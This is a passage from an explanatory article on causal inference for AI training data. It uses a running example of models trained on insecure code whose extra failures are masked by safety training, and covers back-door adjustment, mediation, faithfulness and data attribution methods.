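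The crude comparison uses the two observed figures, which come from different rows. It would be fair if the groups were exchangeable, meaning they would fail equally often under the same treatment. They are not, because without insecure code the first group would fail at 7.5% and the second fails at 17.5%. König and colleagues stress that observational data alone can't test exchangeability. Half of the cells are always missing, and filling them in requires either an experiment or prior knowledge of how the models were made.

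König and colleagues adapt potential outcomes to AI by defining the effect of a change relative to one training recipe, written ψ:

**τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]**

Here *a* is the change to the recipe, such as adding insecure code, and *y* is the outcome, such as the failure rate. The first term is the expected outcome with the change, and the second is the expected outcome without it. The expectation averages over any random variation left after the recipe fixes everything controllable.

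In the 120 models, the effect of adding insecure code is +10 points for every recipe. But in the earlier variant where the code makes safety training work better, the effect is +10 or −4 depending on the recipe, and no recipe in the collection has the average effect of +3. A developer with one recipe should care about the effect for that recipe. König and colleagues point out that studies pooling many model families estimate the average, which can mislead such a developer. Defining the effect separately for each recipe also makes the dispute over unanimity much less important, since each laboratory can ask about its own recipe without deciding whether the code "causes failures" in general.

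### The back-door rule

Nobody is likely to retrain 120 large models to fill in the missing cells. A causal graph shows when an investigator can calculate the answer from the models that exist. In the example, each laboratory has a house recipe, the standard recipe it reuses from model to model:

```
                 C (insecure code)
               ↗                   ↘
House recipe                         F (failure)
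               ↘                   ↗
                 P (safety training)
```

The missing arrows are also assumptions. There is no arrow from C to P because we assume that finding insecure code does not lead a laboratory to add safety training.

If H is the house recipe, the graph allows an investigator to break the probability of any combination of the four factors into pieces, one for each factor given its direct causes:

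Pr(H) × Pr(C | H) × Pr(P | H) × Pr(F | C & P)

Setting C by an intervention cuts the arrow from H to C. This removes the second piece and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not change the others. Summing over the possible house recipes then leaves only the failure rates in the rows of the original table, weighted by how common P is among all the models.

The same result follows from the paths in the graph. The path C → F carries the effect of the code. The other path between them, C ← H → P → F, starts with an arrow pointing into C and carries an association that isn't an effect of C. Pearl calls this a back-door path. Under the back-door rule, holding a set of factors Z fixed gives the causal effect of C on F if Z contains no effect of C and blocks every back-door path. Fixing a factor blocks any path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into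 that factor. In that case, the path is already blocked, and fixing the factor opens it.

P satisfies the rule. So does the house recipe, although holding it fixed would help only if each laboratory had trained some models with the code and some without. Once a set satisfies the rule, the adjustment formula gives the answer:

**Pr(F | do(C)) = Σ Pr(F | C & z) × Pr(z)**

where the sum runs over the possible values *z* of the fixed factors. Half of the 120 models have P, so

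with insecure code: ½ × 15% + ½ × 30% = **22.5%**

without it: ½ × 5% + ½ × 20% = **12.5%**

The crude rate of 17.5% for models with the code is an average of the same 15% and 30%, but weighted five-sixths and one-sixth to match how common P is among the models where somebody *finds* the code.

Dupré's average over fair samples is the same sum, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial also aims to measure it. Random assignment physically removes the influence represented by the arrow into C, so about half of each group would have P. Dupré took his choice of which factors to hold fixed from the older theories, and the graph adds a reason for that choice.

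The rule also explains why an investigator can leave out causes of failure that are unrelated to C, such as model size. The only paths from C to F through them have arrows meeting at F, where they are already blocked. With three such causes and P there are 16 combinations to compare under Cartwright's principle, but two are enough for the back-door rule. (Fixing the extra causes may still make the estimate more precise.)

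Controlling for more variables can even introduce bias. Suppose a laboratory audits only models that are very large or were trained on insecure code, and an investigator looks only at the audited models. Every audited model that was not trained on the code is very large, so the code is associated with smaller size among audited models, even though the two are unrelated among all models. If large models fail more often, the code will look safer than it is.

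All of this depends on the causal graph being correct. If insecure code (C) led laboratories to add safety training (P), the figures for the 120 models could be exactly the same, but P would be an effect of C, so the rule would forbid holding P fixed.

### Did the insecure code cause this failure?

Training on insecure code causes failures, but it did not necessarily cause any particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two children, Billy and Suzy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Billy's throw raises the probability that the bottle will break from 50% to 95%, and throws like his generally break bottles, but his rock misses and Suzy's breaks the bottle. Likewise, a model trained on insecure code may give dangerous medical advice that it would have given without that training.

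*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Epidemiologists consider this probability for a patient's exposure to a toxin, and courts for a defendant's product.

In the example, the 60 models trained on insecure code failed on 1,050 of 6,000 prompts, or 17.5%. Without the code, they would have failed on 450, or 7.5%. If insecure code never prevents a failure, those 450 failures are all among the 1,050. The other 600, about 57% of these models' failures, would not have happened without the code, even though models trained without it fail just as often.

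Tian and Pearl's formula gives the same result from the overall rates:

PN = [Pr(F) − Pr(F | do(not-C))] / Pr(C & F) = (0.175 − 0.125) / 0.0875 ≈ 0.57

The 57% can be split into two parts. The first is the excess risk used in epidemiology, which is the crude difference as a share of the failure rate with C. It is zero here, so the entire 57% comes from the second part, which corrects for confounding.

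The correction could matter in court. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a relative risk above 2, where the harm is more than twice as common among people exposed to the product as among those who weren't. Without confounding, this is a cautious test of whether the product more probably than not caused the harm. In the 120 models the relative risk is exactly 1, so a court using the test would find for the developer, even though the code more probably than not caused any given failure.

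The figure also depends on what the investigator knows about the failing model. Safety-trained models with insecure code in their training data produced 750 failures and would have produced 250 without it, so the code accounts for two-thirds of the failures. In models without safety training, it accounts for only 100 of 300. The code raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, but safety training has already prevented most of the failures that would have happened for other reasons. A failure in a safety-trained model is therefore more likely to have been caused by the code.

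Tian and Pearl's own invented example is more extreme. A man has died after taking a drug. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 patients died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, only 2 in 1,000 users died, against 28 in 1,000 non-users. Together, these figures imply that the drug killed every user who died, even though it looks barely harmful in the experiment and protective among patients who chose. Half of the patients who chose were non-users, so their deaths alone come to 14 in 1,000 of all patients. That is also the total that would have died if nobody had taken the drug, so none of the users who died would have died without it. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, much as unprotected models in the running example tend not to have insecure code. The experiment by itself would have suggested a 12.5% chance that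 the drug caused the man's death.

The assumption that C never prevents a failure is hard to check, because nobody can observe the same model answering the same prompt both with and without the code in its training data. If the code causes failures on some prompts and prevents them on others, 57% is only a lower bound on the share of failures it caused. The failure rates would be the same even if the code had prevented all 450 failures that would have occurred without it and caused all 1,050 that did occur.

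Tian and Pearl also assume that the circumstances of the case are the same in the actual and hypothetical scenarios. They find this reasonable for mechanical devices and patients, but less so for economies. The assumption needs some care for language models, because a model often chooses its words partly at random and retraining with a different random seed produces a somewhat different model. Whether "this answer" would have been harmless without the code may be undefined until the investigator specifies which of those random choices to keep.

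### When either of two sources is enough

The interventional criterion works well for masking by a confounder, but less well for redundant causes. Suppose a laboratory with no safety training gets insecure code from two sources, an archive of student exercises and a programming forum. Either source alone raises the failure rate by 10 points, and adding the other doesn't raise it further.

| Insecure code in the training data | Failure rate |
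|---|---|
| Exercises and forum | 30% |
| Exercises only | 30% |
| Forum only | 30% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing either the forum posts or the exercises alone has no effect on failures, so relative to this recipe, the criterion counts neither source as a cause. Yet removing both would prevent a third of the failures. There is no confounding here, since the laboratory would find no effect even if it ran the ideal experiment on each source separately, however many models it retrained.

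Each experiment correctly shows what would happen if the laboratory removed that source and kept the other, but the two results don't show that both sources are harmless. The laboratory could treat all the insecure code as a single training property and remove it together. It could also change the background first, as geneticists do when a backup gene takes over whenever they switch off the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they fix the backup gene in its inactive state and then vary the original. Similarly, the laboratory could leave out the exercises and then compare models with and without the forum posts, which would fail 30% and 20% of the time, respectively.

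Theories of actual causation build this second remedy into their definitions. In a standard example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, but, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains, the definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed still counts both as causes. It allows the investigator to suppose that the match was never dropped, in which case the fire depends on the lightning.

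By contrast, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) counts the match and the lightning together as the cause, and each as only part of it, because both would have to change for the forest to survive. This modified definition seems more useful for someone trying to repair a model, since it identifies the whole set of data that has to be removed. The original definition gives an answer closer to what someone wants to know when deciding whether the forum's data was dangerous to use.

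The answer can also depend on how finely the investigator divides the data. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses a train that can reach its destination by either of two tracks. Whether the switch counts as a cause of the train's arrival depends on whether the causal model has one variable for both tracks or a separate variable for each. They hold that no model is provably the right one, but that a model needs enough variables to express every situation the modeller considers reasonable. The laboratory finds a 10-point effect if it uses a single variable for "insecure code", but if it uses one for each source, it has to test the sources in combination.

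### Tracing a behaviour to individual training examples

Data attribution methods try to identify the training examples most responsible for a model's behaviour. The basic standard is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example, retrains the model and measures what changes. Redundancy is a serious problem when removing single examples, because a large dataset may contain thousands that teach much the same thing. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, not what it shares with other examples.

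*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small demonstration with clustered data points. Removing a data point that has a neighbour in its cluster does not move the model's decision boundary, so its leave-one-out value is zero. Only a data point alone in its cluster gets any credit. The Shapley value instead averages what an example adds over all the subsets of data it might join. For the two sources above, whichever came first would add 10 points and the other nothing, so each would get 5. This divides the credit sensibly between two sources, but when many examples share the credit, each gets very little. In the demonstration, data points in larger clusters got smaller values. If 1,000 near-identical examples were jointly responsible for the 10 points, each would get a hundredth of a point, and an investigator looking for the worst individual examples could easily miss them all.

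Scoring groups of examples avoids this problem, but the usual shortcut of adding up individual scores does not. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers often get those scores from influence functions, which use the model's estimated response to a tiny change in an example's weight to estimate the effect of removing that example. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the sum treats the examples as independent. It overestimates the effect of adding two near-duplicates and tends to underestimate the effect of removing a group of similar examples. They added a term for each pair of examples, which is large and positive when the two push the model in similar directions. The corrected scores tracked the results of actually removing groups better than the plain sums did on all six combinations of dataset and model they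 tested.

However, the correction probably can't solve the problem of the two sources, because it extrapolates from small changes around the trained model. A failure that persists until the last copy is removed may barely respond to such changes. When removing similar examples would reduce an unwanted quantity, as with harmful data, the extra term makes the predicted benefit smaller than the plain sum. This captures diminishing returns, but with redundant sources the entire benefit comes only when the last one is removed.

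Even a real effect of a training example can be hard to detect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small network was trained on data about concrete. The outputs varied so much between training runs that removing any one example made little visible difference, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. A correlation emerged only when the researchers averaged over many runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) accordingly takes the average effect over retrainings as the true value, which it equates with the average treatment effect of removing the example. It adds that the effects of removing groups of examples are more stable.

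Researchers can reduce the noise by holding more of the training run fixed. In an experiment in *LoRIF* (2026), the models trained with and without a given example started from the same random weights and received the remaining data in the same order and batches. Removing the example only shrank its batch from eight examples to seven. Testing 50 examples this way over 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

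Holding more fixed, such as the order of the training data, can also change the question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that data a model meets later in training has more influence on its behaviour. How much an example matters when a laboratory reshuffles the data and retrains is therefore a different question from how much it affected this particular model, with its actual training history. An example that happened to come last could affect the finished model a great deal but have very little effect on average over reshufflings. Biderman and colleagues complain that attribution research often confuses the two questions. The first suits a laboratory planning its next model, and the second suits an investigator explaining a past failure.

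Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They define an example's influence relative to the behaviour of interest, the change made to the example, and the process that turns this change into a new model. They showed that these choices matter even without estimation error, using a simple classifier of clothing pictures for which they could compute the effects precisely. The ranking of training examples depended on whether they removed an example or gave it extra weight, and on whether they measured the model's error on a test picture or its raw score for the answer. Rankings based on a single training step were almost unrelated to rankings based on letting the model settle fully after a tiny change in an example's weight.

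Behaviour is particularly difficult to measure for failures like those in the running example, because influence functions need a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and whether an answer counts as misaligned is a judgement about the whole text. Researchers therefore substitute something like the model's loss on one chosen answer, which measures how improbable that text is under the model. Li and colleagues found that measures closer to the behaviour of interest could identify relevant training examples that the default loss had obscured. The insecure code may still be harmful even if an attribution method gives it a low score, because the method may have traced the wording of one bad answer instead of the tendency to give bad answers.

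## When the protection is itself a consequence of the harmful property

Suppose every number in the 120-model table stays the same but the laboratories behave differently. Whether a model has insecure code in its training data now has nothing to do with its laboratory's habits. Developers scan the data after collecting it, and when they find insecure code they usually respond by adding safety training. As a result, 50 of the 60 models with the code get safety training, compared with 10 of the 60 without it. P has become a mediator, a factor that C brings about and that in turn changes the failure rate:

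```
C (insecure code) ─────────────→ F (failure)
          ↘                    ↗
            P (safety training)
```

An experimenter could toss a coin to decide which models get insecure code, then let the developers respond as usual. With the code, five-sixths of the models would get safety training, and the failure rate would be ⅚ × 15% + ⅙ × 30% = 17.5%. Without it, one-sixth would get safety training, and the rate would be ⅙ × 5% + ⅚ × 20% = 17.5%. Adding insecure code therefore leaves the overall failure rate unchanged, although it adds 10 points among both protected and unprotected models. When the laboratories' habits determined both C and P, the same coin tosses would have broken the link between them and given rates of 22.5% and 12.5%. Here the developers respond after the toss, so C still affects P.

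### Total and direct effects

The zero and the 10 points are both correct, but they answer different questions. The total effect of C is the change in the failure rate when somebody sets C and everything that depends on it responds as it normally would. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes this as what a randomised experiment normally measures. The controlled direct effect is the change when somebody sets C and also holds the mediator at a chosen level *p*:

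**total effect = Pr(F | do(C)) − Pr(F | do(not-C))**

**controlled direct effect = Pr(F | do(C), do(P = *p*)) − Pr(F | do(not-C), do(P = *p*))**

In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect measures how much the drug helps a population that keeps using aspirin as it does now. A doctor deciding whether patients should take aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin.

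Similarly, a developer deciding whether to adopt a dataset that contains insecure code needs the total effect, which is zero, if the laboratory will scan the dataset and respond as usual. A developer who later considers dropping safety training needs the direct effect without P. If the laboratories dropped safety training from every model, the failure rate would rise from 17.5% to 20% for models without the code and from 17.5% to 30% for models with it. Even under the usual process, the code means that the laboratories have to give 40 more models safety training to keep the failure rate at 17.5%.

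The effect that König and colleagues define relative to a single recipe also depends on whether the protection P stays fixed or responds to the harmful property. If safety training is a fixed part of the recipe, adding insecure code raises the failure rate by 10 points. If the recipe instead adds safety training only when a scan finds insecure code, adding the code triggers that training, and the failure rate falls from 20% to 15%. An investigator therefore has to specify which case applies.

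In the earlier variant where insecure code makes safety training work better, the controlled direct effect of the code is +10 points without safety training and −4 with it. The total effect under the usual process is −11.7 points. Neither is the effect the code would have if the scanner broke. Developers would then stop responding to the code, and safety training would go only to the one-sixth of models that get it anyway. The code would raise the failure rate by ⅚ × 10 − ⅙ × 4, or about 7.7 points. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect. It leaves the mediator at the level each model would have had without the code, instead of setting one level for all models. A drug company would want this figure if it planned to remove the headache and needed to know whether the drug would still work. Measuring it usually takes extra assumptions, because nobody can observe which models with the code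 would have had safety training without the code.

The table fits both accounts of the laboratories, so it can't show whether the total effect of insecure code is 10 points or zero. Settling this requires other evidence, such as records of whether a laboratory chose its safety training before or after it scanned the data.

### Contraceptive pills and thrombosis

The standard example of a cause with two opposing effects is Hesslow's case of contraceptive pills. The pills may cause thrombosis (blood clots) by changing the blood, but they also reduce it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis just as often as women who don't. Hesslow used the case in a 1976 paper to argue against Suppes's theory, which he could not see surviving without the idea that causes raise the probability of their effects.

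According to Pearl, people care about the direct effect of the pill because it is a stable biological relationship. The total effect depends on how likely a woman is to become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other circumstances. A woman who would not become pregnant even without the pill gets the harm without the compensating benefit. Similarly, the total effect of insecure code depends on how a laboratory responds to it. The effect is +10 points in a laboratory that never responds and −5 in one that adds safety training if and only if it finds the code.

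Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, write the example as a linear system. With *e*₁ and *e*₂ standing for unrelated random influences, it amounts to:

pregnancy = −*a* × pill + *e*₁

thrombosis = *b* × pregnancy + *c* × pill + *e*₂

Substituting the first line into the second gives:

**thrombosis = (*c* − *a* × *b*) × pill + *b* × *e*₁ + *e*₂**

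If *c* equals *a* × *b*, the pill drops out of the equation and only the random influences remain. For the 120 models, the corresponding sum is 10 − 15 × ⅔ = 0. This is the masking formula again, but the second term is now a real effect of C instead of a bias in the comparison.

If the two effects of the pill cancel, prescribing it to more women would not change how often thrombosis occurs, so the pill does not cause thrombosis by the interventional criterion. It does count as a cause if a second intervention holds pregnancy fixed. Weinberger sees no conflict between these results, because a causal graph can include an arrow from the pill to thrombosis and still correctly imply that the pill's net effect is zero.

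### Why methods that learn causes from data assume faithfulness

Cancellation is a bigger problem for investigators who don't know the causal graph and hope to learn it from the data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) surveys a family of algorithms for this. The algorithms start with a line between every pair of variables, then delete a line when its two variables turn out to be statistically independent, either overall or with some of the other variables held fixed.

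Deleting a line on this evidence assumes faithfulness, meaning that statistical independence reflects missing causal links rather than effects that cancel. Formally, every independence in the data must follow from the shape of the graph, whatever the strengths of its arrows. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a graph that links every variable to every other is compatible with any data, as *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) points out.

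Given only C, P and F for the 120 models, such an algorithm would return the wrong graph. C and F are independent overall, so the algorithm would delete the line between them. P is associated with both, and C and F become associated once P is held fixed, which is the usual sign of two arrows pointing into P. The algorithm would therefore return C → P ← F, which would mean that insecure code does not cause failures and that failures lead to safety training. An investigator might well believe this, since a laboratory could add safety training after seeing a model fail.

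Masking by a confounder also violates faithfulness. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis et al., 2026) gives an example in which a hidden factor influences two variables and exactly offsets the effect of one on the other.

### Is cancellation an unlikely coincidence?

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines defended faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation has probability zero. In the linear system, the three strengths *a*, *b* and *c* correspond to a point in three-dimensional space. The points where *c* = *a* × *b* form a surface, which has no volume. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to hitting a particular line on a dartboard with an infinitely thin dart. The argument requires each strength to vary continuously, even when the other two are known. In the running example,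 cancellation requires a gap of exactly two-thirds in how common safety training is. With a gap of 0.65, insecure code would raise the failure rate by a quarter of a point.

But an investigator could not detect an effect of a quarter of a point. If failure rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, each group would need about 12,000 models for the margin of error to be as small as the effect. Near-cancellation is also not rare. Suppose the code does 10 points of harm, while the protection is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points and the gap anything from 0 to 1. The probability of exact cancellation is zero, but the total effect has about a 29% chance of being within 4 points of zero. Soares and colleagues point out that investigators can't use a finite sample to distinguish approximate failures of faithfulness from exact ones, and Marx and colleagues note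 that apparent failures are surprisingly common in finite samples.

Andersen's *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013) questions the step from zero volume to zero probability. Rational numbers also take up no space on the number line, but people use them constantly because they don't pick numbers at random. Evolution doesn't set the strengths of biological effects at random either. Running heats the body but also makes it sweat, which cools it, and animals in which heating and cooling were badly out of balance were less likely to survive.

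Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides. The slugs seal off their mantle, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells regulate the salt inside the cells. The water outside affects the cells in several ways, but their internal salt level doesn't depend on it over a wide range of saltiness. This is harder to dismiss as coincidence than effects that cancel at only one value.

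Similarly, cold weather cools a house, but a thermostat keeps the indoor temperature almost constant by making the furnace burn more fuel. The weather therefore has almost no correlation with indoor temperature, which it affects directly, but a strong correlation with fuel use, which it affects only through the thermostat. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems in general produce this pattern, and that it persists when the strengths of the effects change.

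Correlations can also disappear without a regulator or two opposing paths. *When Dependence Disappears* describes a simple model of predators and prey in which predators' effect on prey growth has one sign while the populations collapse and the opposite sign while they recover. If the two phases last equally long, the association nearly vanishes in the combined data. The paper says exact independence is probably rare in such systems, but argues that a weak enough association misleads an investigator just as badly.

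### Adjusting safety training to meet a target

People can also produce cancellation deliberately. In an example Weinberger takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads and expects drivers to speed and have more fatal accidents. It hires police to enforce the speed limit, but its budget covers only enough officers to offset the extra deaths. Better roads then have no net effect on deaths, because they lead to both more speeding and more policing. The city might not need to predict these effects, since it could wait for deaths to rise and then hire police until deaths returned to the old level.

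AI developers might produce the same pattern if they adjust their safety training until a failure rate meets a target. This is an inference, because these examples concern cities, organisms and thermostats rather than AI training. Suppose each developer adds safety training until a model fails on 17.5% of prompts, then stops to save money. Models trained on insecure code start at 30% and need 12.5 points of protection to reach that rate, while models trained without it start at 20% and need 2.5. If the code did 14 points of harm instead of 10, the developers would add 4 more points of protection and the failure rates would still match. The harm would show up in the amount of safety training.

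One limit of the comparison is that a target for failures is usually a ceiling, and a laboratory has no reason to make a model worse because it does better than required. With a target of 25%, models without the code would stay at 20% and those with it would come down only to 25%, so half the harm would remain visible. Even if the rates matched on the laboratory's own test, an investigator who measured a different kind of failure might still find a difference. Steel's defence of faithfulness makes the related point that policymakers who aim for cancellation may not achieve it. They are sure to succeed if they can control the effects and no random disturbance upsets the balance, but either condition may fail.

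Laboratories could get a similar result by discarding models instead of adjusting them. If they released only models that met the target, released models trained with and without insecure code might fail about equally often, even if far more of the models trained with it had been discarded. Weinberger (2017) similarly explains balanced biological systems as a selection bias from studying only the organisms that survived.

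Weinberger argues that such cases look like failures of faithfulness only because the graph leaves out the policymaker's decision or the selection. Once the graph includes it, the association returns as long as some decisions would not have produced a balance. Investigators could therefore look for laboratories, or periods, in which nobody adjusted the safety training, or test models before the adjustment, when the failure rates would still be 30% and 20%. Andersen gives the same advice about timing, since an instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds will miss a process that returns to balance in 50.

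### When a cancellation can be detected

Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes distinguished failures of faithfulness that are detectable from the data from those that are not. A failure is undetectable if some wrong graph accounts for all the independencies without any cancellation. The three-variable case is undetectable because C → P ← F fits the 120 models perfectly.

A longer path can make the cancellation detectable. Suppose safety training reduces failures only by making the model refuse more requests, and the investigator also records refusals. The algorithm would then reduce the graph to a chain linking the code, safety training, refusals and failure in that order, with no two arrows pointing to the same variable. Every such chain implies that the code and failure are associated, but they are not associated in the data, so the investigator can tell that the data violate faithfulness.

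Knowing the order of events also helps. Failures on a test given after training can't have caused the safety training, which rules out C → P ← F for the 120 models. It does not rule out a hidden factor that influences both safety training and failure. Suppose the coin-toss experiment has assigned the code, neither the code nor safety training has any effect, and each group of 60 models comes from three kinds of developer:

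| Developers | Models in each group | When they add safety training | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | Always | 5% |
| Average | 40 | Only if they find insecure code | 17.5% |
| Careless | 10 | Never | 30% |

In the group with the code, the careful and average developers add safety training. Their 50 models have an average failure rate of 15%, and the other 10 models have a rate of 30%. In the group without the code, only the careful developers add safety training. Their 10 models have a failure rate of 5%, and the other 50 average 20%. These figures match the 120-model table, but now the code is harmless, and the 10-point gap in each row comes entirely from which developers add safety training.

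Assigning C at random can't separate this possibility from a real harm that safety training offsets, because both would produce the same table. The investigator has to assign P as well, which is Pearl's experimental method for estimating a controlled direct effect. If the code does harm, the four combinations of C and P will have failure rates of 30%, 20%, 15% and 5%. If carefulness explains everything, all four rates will be 17.5%.

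In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) build a general method on this idea. They argue that cancellation is very likely in engineered and evolved systems, and give the example of a gene whose suppression leaves another gene's activity unchanged because a third gene compensates. Changing several variables at once can expose the hidden link. Their method still needs a weaker form of faithfulness, in which changing a variable must visibly affect anything it influences through only one path. For the 120 models, this requires that adding insecure code change how often developers add safety training, and it does. They tested the method on synthetic data because real datasets with enough simultaneous interventions were not available.

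When retraining models in all four combinations costs too much, an investigator could use a less strict assumption. Soares and colleagues propose that the strength of an observed association limits how strong the effect is likely to be, and that researchers should estimate this limit from similar problems that also have randomised experiments. A laboratory could do this with small models that are cheap enough to retrain. But the limit would probably be too low if the laboratory adjusted safety training to meet a target only for its large models.

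## Comparing models that already exist

Training one of the largest language models takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. Researchers who can't afford to experiment at that scale can compare existing models instead. König and colleagues describe the usual method. Researchers build a table with one row for each training run and columns for the known parts of the training recipe and for results such as benchmark scores. They then fit a statistical model that predicts the results from the recipe. Researchers have used this method to estimate how performance grows with scale and to choose better mixtures of training data.

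Comparing existing models lets researchers study models of the size that matters. Experiments on small models alone can't rule out that an effect would change in a large one. But according to König and colleagues, in most studies of existing models, researchers simply assume that the associations they find are causal.

### What makes existing models hard to compare

Adjusting for a confounder requires its value for every model, and developers often don't disclose it. Many keep even the number of parameters secret, and developers who let anyone download a model often don't publish the mixture of data it was trained on. Researchers may therefore use a stand-in, such as how well a model predicts a certain kind of text in place of how much of that text it was trained on. But stand-ins can mislead. If an investigator judged whether a model had seen insecure code by asking it to write some, a model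 that had learned to refuse such requests in safety training would look as if it had never seen any, even if it had.

Calendar time confounds many of these comparisons. It can cause the effects of changes in training data to be attributed to new architectures, and it could also mask a harm. Suppose newer models have seen more unfiltered code from the web and have also had more safety training. The year of release would then confound the comparison in the same way as the laboratory's house recipe in the running example, and could produce exactly the same table.

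König and colleagues describe a partial remedy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that newer models had simply had more practice at the test task, so they gave the models in their sample extra training on data relevant to it. An investigator could similarly give all 120 models the same safety training before testing them. If a second round has no effect on models that have already had this training, the models trained on insecure code would then fail on 15% of prompts and the others on 5%, revealing the 10-point harm. However, this comparison measures how the models behave after the added safety training, not as released. If safety training blocked every failure, both groups would fail on 0% of prompts, and the harm to models released without it would stay hidden.

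Small samples make confounding worse. A recipe has far more parts than there are well-documented models, and the proportions of different data sources alone can run to thousands of numbers. Researchers therefore leave out most of the recipe and assume a simple relationship for the rest. If they leave out safety training, they cannot adjust for it.

Pooling several model families gives a larger sample, but the effect of a training property may differ between families. König and colleagues cite findings that the best choice of training data can reverse when other training settings change. Estimating the effect separately for each family requires more models per family, but investigators pool families because they have too few models.

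### Models that never enter the sample

Outside investigators can usually compare only the models that a laboratory has released. König and colleagues cite evidence from Singh and colleagues that some developers tested many private variants of a model and published only the best score. A high score then partly reflects whether the developer had the resources to try many variants. Other training practices common among these developers will therefore look more effective than they are.

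If developers withhold the models that fail safety tests, harmful training data can look beneficial. Suppose they withhold any model that fails on more than 25% of prompts. Of the 120 models, this removes the 10 unprotected ones with insecure code, which fail at 30%. The other 50 models with the code fail at 15%, while the models without it still fail at 17.5%, so the code appears to *lower* the failure rate by 2.5 points. Sorting the models by P would still reveal the harm among protected models, but no unprotected models with the code would be left to compare.

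In reality, failure rates vary among models of the same kind, so selection can bias the comparison even when P is held fixed. Suppose the failure rates of unprotected models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, centred on 30% with the code and 20% without it. About 16% of the models with the code would pass the test, compared with 84% of those without it. The models that passed would have average failure rates of about 22.4% and 18.6%, so the 10-point harm would appear as a difference of less than 4 points. Adjusting for more factors wouldn't correct this, because the withheld models would still be missing from the comparison. The clearest sign of harm would be the share of models withheld, which an investigator could learn only from the developers.

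### Adjusting for known confounders

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to estimate the effects of training data without retraining, in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They asked why a model completes a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in" the way it does. The model may have learned the fact, or it may just name the place that its training text mentions most often alongside Obama.

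The researchers drew a causal graph linking facts, wordings and word counts to the model's answer, and used the back-door rule to decide which variables to hold fixed. For each subject, they then paired the term that appeared with it most often in the text with the second most frequent one. For example, the browser Safari appeared in the same sentence as Apple 269 times and in the same sentence as Google 256 times. Because the most frequent term is often also the right answer, they added 194 sentence patterns for which it probably isn't, such as one saying the product "was sold to" a company.

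The researchers tested 32 models, including 25 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. In those 25, being the most frequent companion made a word about 18 percentage points more likely to be the model's answer. The effect was close to zero in untrained models, which suggests that the method did not create it. The effect was only about 6 points in RoBERTa, another type of model, which the researchers had to train themselves because the original's training data was not public.

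These estimates depend on the graph being right. Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of most non-experimental studies, including their own, and they left testing how much of it their results could withstand to later work. They also compared facts within each model rather than comparing models. Differences between laboratories therefore don't affect the comparison, but it can't show whether insecure code makes a whole model fail more often.

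### When there are no comparable models

Adjustment can fail even if the investigator has recorded every confounder. To hold P fixed, the investigator needs models with and without C among the protected models, and again among the unprotected ones. Statisticians call this requirement overlap, or positivity. Suppose every model with insecure code had safety training and no other model did:

| | Failure rate with C | Failure rate without C |
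|---|---|---|
| Models without P | no models | 20% (60 models) |
| Models with P | 15% (60 models) | no models |

The crude difference is −5 points, but neither row includes models both with and without insecure code. The adjustment formula requires both of the missing rates, and each could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average effect of insecure code could be anywhere from −52.5 to +47.5 points. If the investigator assumes that safety training never makes a model fail more often, the lower limit rises to −5 points. A larger sample of the same kind would not narrow this range.

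Overlap can also be too thin to be useful. If there were only 12 models in the same proportions as the original 120, only one unprotected model would have insecure code and only one protected model would lack it. If failure rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the adjusted effect of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with just under 5 for 120 models. Those two models may also be unusual, since their developers presumably had some reason to depart from normal training. For example, a laboratory might have skipped safety training for a model because it already behaved well.

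The best remedy is often to train models for the empty cells. Even a few would help more than many additional models of the common kinds.

### Comparisons within one training run

Researchers can avoid differences between laboratories by studying a single training run. They compare documents or words that received some treatment during the run with those that did not.

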